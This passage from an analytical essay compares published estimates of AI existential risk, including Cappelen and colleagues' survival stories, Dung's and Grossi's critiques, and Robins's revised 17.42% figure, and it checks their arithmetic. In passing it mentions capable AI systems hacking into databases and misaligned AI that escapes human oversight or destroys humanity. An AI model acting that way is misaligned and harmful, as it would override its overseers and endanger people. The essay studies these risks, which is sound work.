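"AI Survival Stories" rejects the strong optimist's view because every story of how humanity survives AI faces serious difficulties, and it concludes that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. In support, it supposes that scientific barriers and bans together have at most an 80% chance of keeping AI from becoming extremely powerful. That leaves at least a 20% chance of such AI, so keeping the overall risk below 5% would require more than a 75% chance of surviving it through safe goals or oversight.

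Two of their comparisons contain mistakes. They say that someone who gives each of the four stories a chance between 5% and 25% should put the risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power (24% is the result for five stories). They also say that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but it is about three times as high (99.99% compared with 34%). It is the pessimist's chance of destruction that is 6,561 times the optimist's.

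Cappelen and colleagues give no earlier estimate of their own that these calculations replaced, so the calculations aren't an example of a check changing an estimate. Some critics of the model have argued that its estimates should be higher, and others that they should be lower.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argued that someone with no reason to favour any answer should put the risk higher than the model first suggests, because of how its layers of protection are related. Such an effect can be large, as it was for the reader torn between Carlsmith's figures and Soares's. Someone who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right would get a risk of 6.25% by giving every story a 50% chance, but 33% by averaging the two views' risks.

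Dung thought the risk could be lower than the model's estimate because the model leaves out some survival stories. He proposed treating that estimate as an upper bound and comparing it with the lower bound from arguments for catastrophe. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

He didn't try this with numbers, but published estimates illustrate how it would work. Carlsmith's original 5% is below the moderate optimist's 6.25%, but his revised figure of more than 10% is above it. Cappelen and colleagues cover a much longer period, which should make their figure higher, but they use a narrower definition of catastrophe. Someone who holds both views would have to decide whether the narrower definition explains the conflict before changing either number.

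Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they were happy to add AI systems restraining one another as a fifth survival story, but they gave no probability for it. If the moderate optimist gives it a 20% chance when the other four fail, her risk estimate falls from 6.25% to 5%. At 50%, it falls to about 3.1%. They said such a world might be safer if aligned and misaligned systems bargained over resources, but that the systems might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity anyway.

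They also agreed in principle that their method gives only an upper bound, but doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. The comparison assumes too much, because people have often seen friends miss parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligent AI, so it's much harder to judge whether the list covers most of the ways one could survive.

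### Robins's reversal

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), Liam Robins compares two estimates he made about a year apart. Both use a list of 11 possible reasons to reject the case for doom, drawn up by Liron Shapira, who runs Doom Debates. The list includes the claims "AGI isn't coming soon" and "Unaligned ASI will spare us" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Robins gave probabilities to most of the claims and combined the probabilities.

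In 2025 this gave him a 37.5% risk, which seemed far too high to him. He reduced it to 3.38%, citing the failure of past predictions of doom, the low estimates of superforecasters, and the apparent calm of AI developers and government officials. Comparing the stepwise answer with his overall judgment therefore lowered his published estimate by a factor of 11. Critics of the method worry about the opposite case, in which the steps give a lower figure than the overall judgment.

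A year later, Robins called this reduction completely wrong. He had also changed three of his answers:

- He lowered the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%, citing better AI agents and breakthroughs that AI had made in mathematics and computer science.
- He lowered the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, partly because more capable systems had still done things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into databases.
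- He raised the chance that people would catch and stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%, because high-profile incidents had drawn a response from companies and governments.

Together these changes raised his stepwise figure only from 37.5% to 42.2%. If he had divided its odds by the same factor as before, he would have published about 4%. Almost all of the rise in his published estimate, from 3.38% to 17.42%, therefore came from the way he adjusted the stepwise figure.

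His figures fit a branching tree better than a single chain. They give exactly 42.22% if harmless or well-aligned AI still has a 20% chance of leading to doom, the chance he gives of things going badly after researchers solve alignment. About 33 percentage points come from hostile AI that nobody stops, and the other nine come from futures where the AI isn't hostile. A chain that counted doom only when every reassuring claim was false would have left out those nine points.

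Robins no longer accepts the calm of developers and officials as evidence against the risk. He thinks such people may overlook a danger, or see it and carry on anyway, and many of them have since spoken publicly about the risk. He also rejects failed predictions of doom as evidence against it. He says that most of those predictions came from people who knew little about the relevant science, and that nobody could have observed an earlier human extinction because no one would have been left to see it.

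That last point may have led him to overcorrect. Bentham's Bulldog discusses it in his review with the example of a man who suspects every day for 27 years that his food is poisoned. The man could never have observed his own death, but he is much more likely to be alive if such suspicions are usually false. His survival is therefore evidence that they are, and humanity's survival is evidence in the same way. The example doesn't show how strong that evidence is in the case of AI, and Robins's objection about who made the earlier predictions still stands.

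Robins kept some weight on the superforecasters. In a survey from May and June 2026, their median estimate was 0.88% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. He gave that figure a weight of 60% and his own a weight of 40%:

0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He admitted that the weight was largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives about 5%. The choice of scale changes the estimate by more than 12 percentage points, while a year of new evidence about the stages changed it by less than five.

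Robins's 95% for AGI by 2040 and the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for 2043 rest on different definitions. Robins means AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks, without their condition about cost. Anyone who accepted both numbers would have to believe that such systems will almost certainly exist but will almost certainly remain too expensive or too limited to do most of the world's work.

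### Figures before and after

The table includes changes with other causes, so that readers can compare them with the effects of the checks.

| Estimate | Check or other cause | Applied by | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Restating the premises | Carlsmith | About 5% | About 5% | He kept the versions consistent |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Not stated | Carlsmith | About 5% | More than 10% | None in the note |
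| Soares | Splitting three premises into six | Soares | 77% | 69%, but he kept the higher figure | He blamed the longer list |
| Kokotajlo | Comparing the product with his overall view | Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | Partly the multiple-stage fallacy |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Merging stages and looking for double counting | Harms | 2.6% | 2.6% | He had already said that he conditioned on earlier failures |
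| Bentham's Bulldog | Factual correction | Bentham's Bulldog | 2.3% (implied) | 2.6% | Advanced models may not need a data centre to run |
| Cappelen and colleagues, moderate optimist | Looking for missing survival stories | Dung | 6.25% | No new figure | They doubted that the omissions mattered much |
| Robins, 2025 | Comparing the stepwise figure with his overall judgment | Robins | 37.5% | 3.38% | The stepwise figure seemed far too high |
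| Robins, 2026 | Reviewing the 2025 reduction and updating three claims | Robins | 3.38% | 17.42% | He decided that most of the reduction was a mistake |
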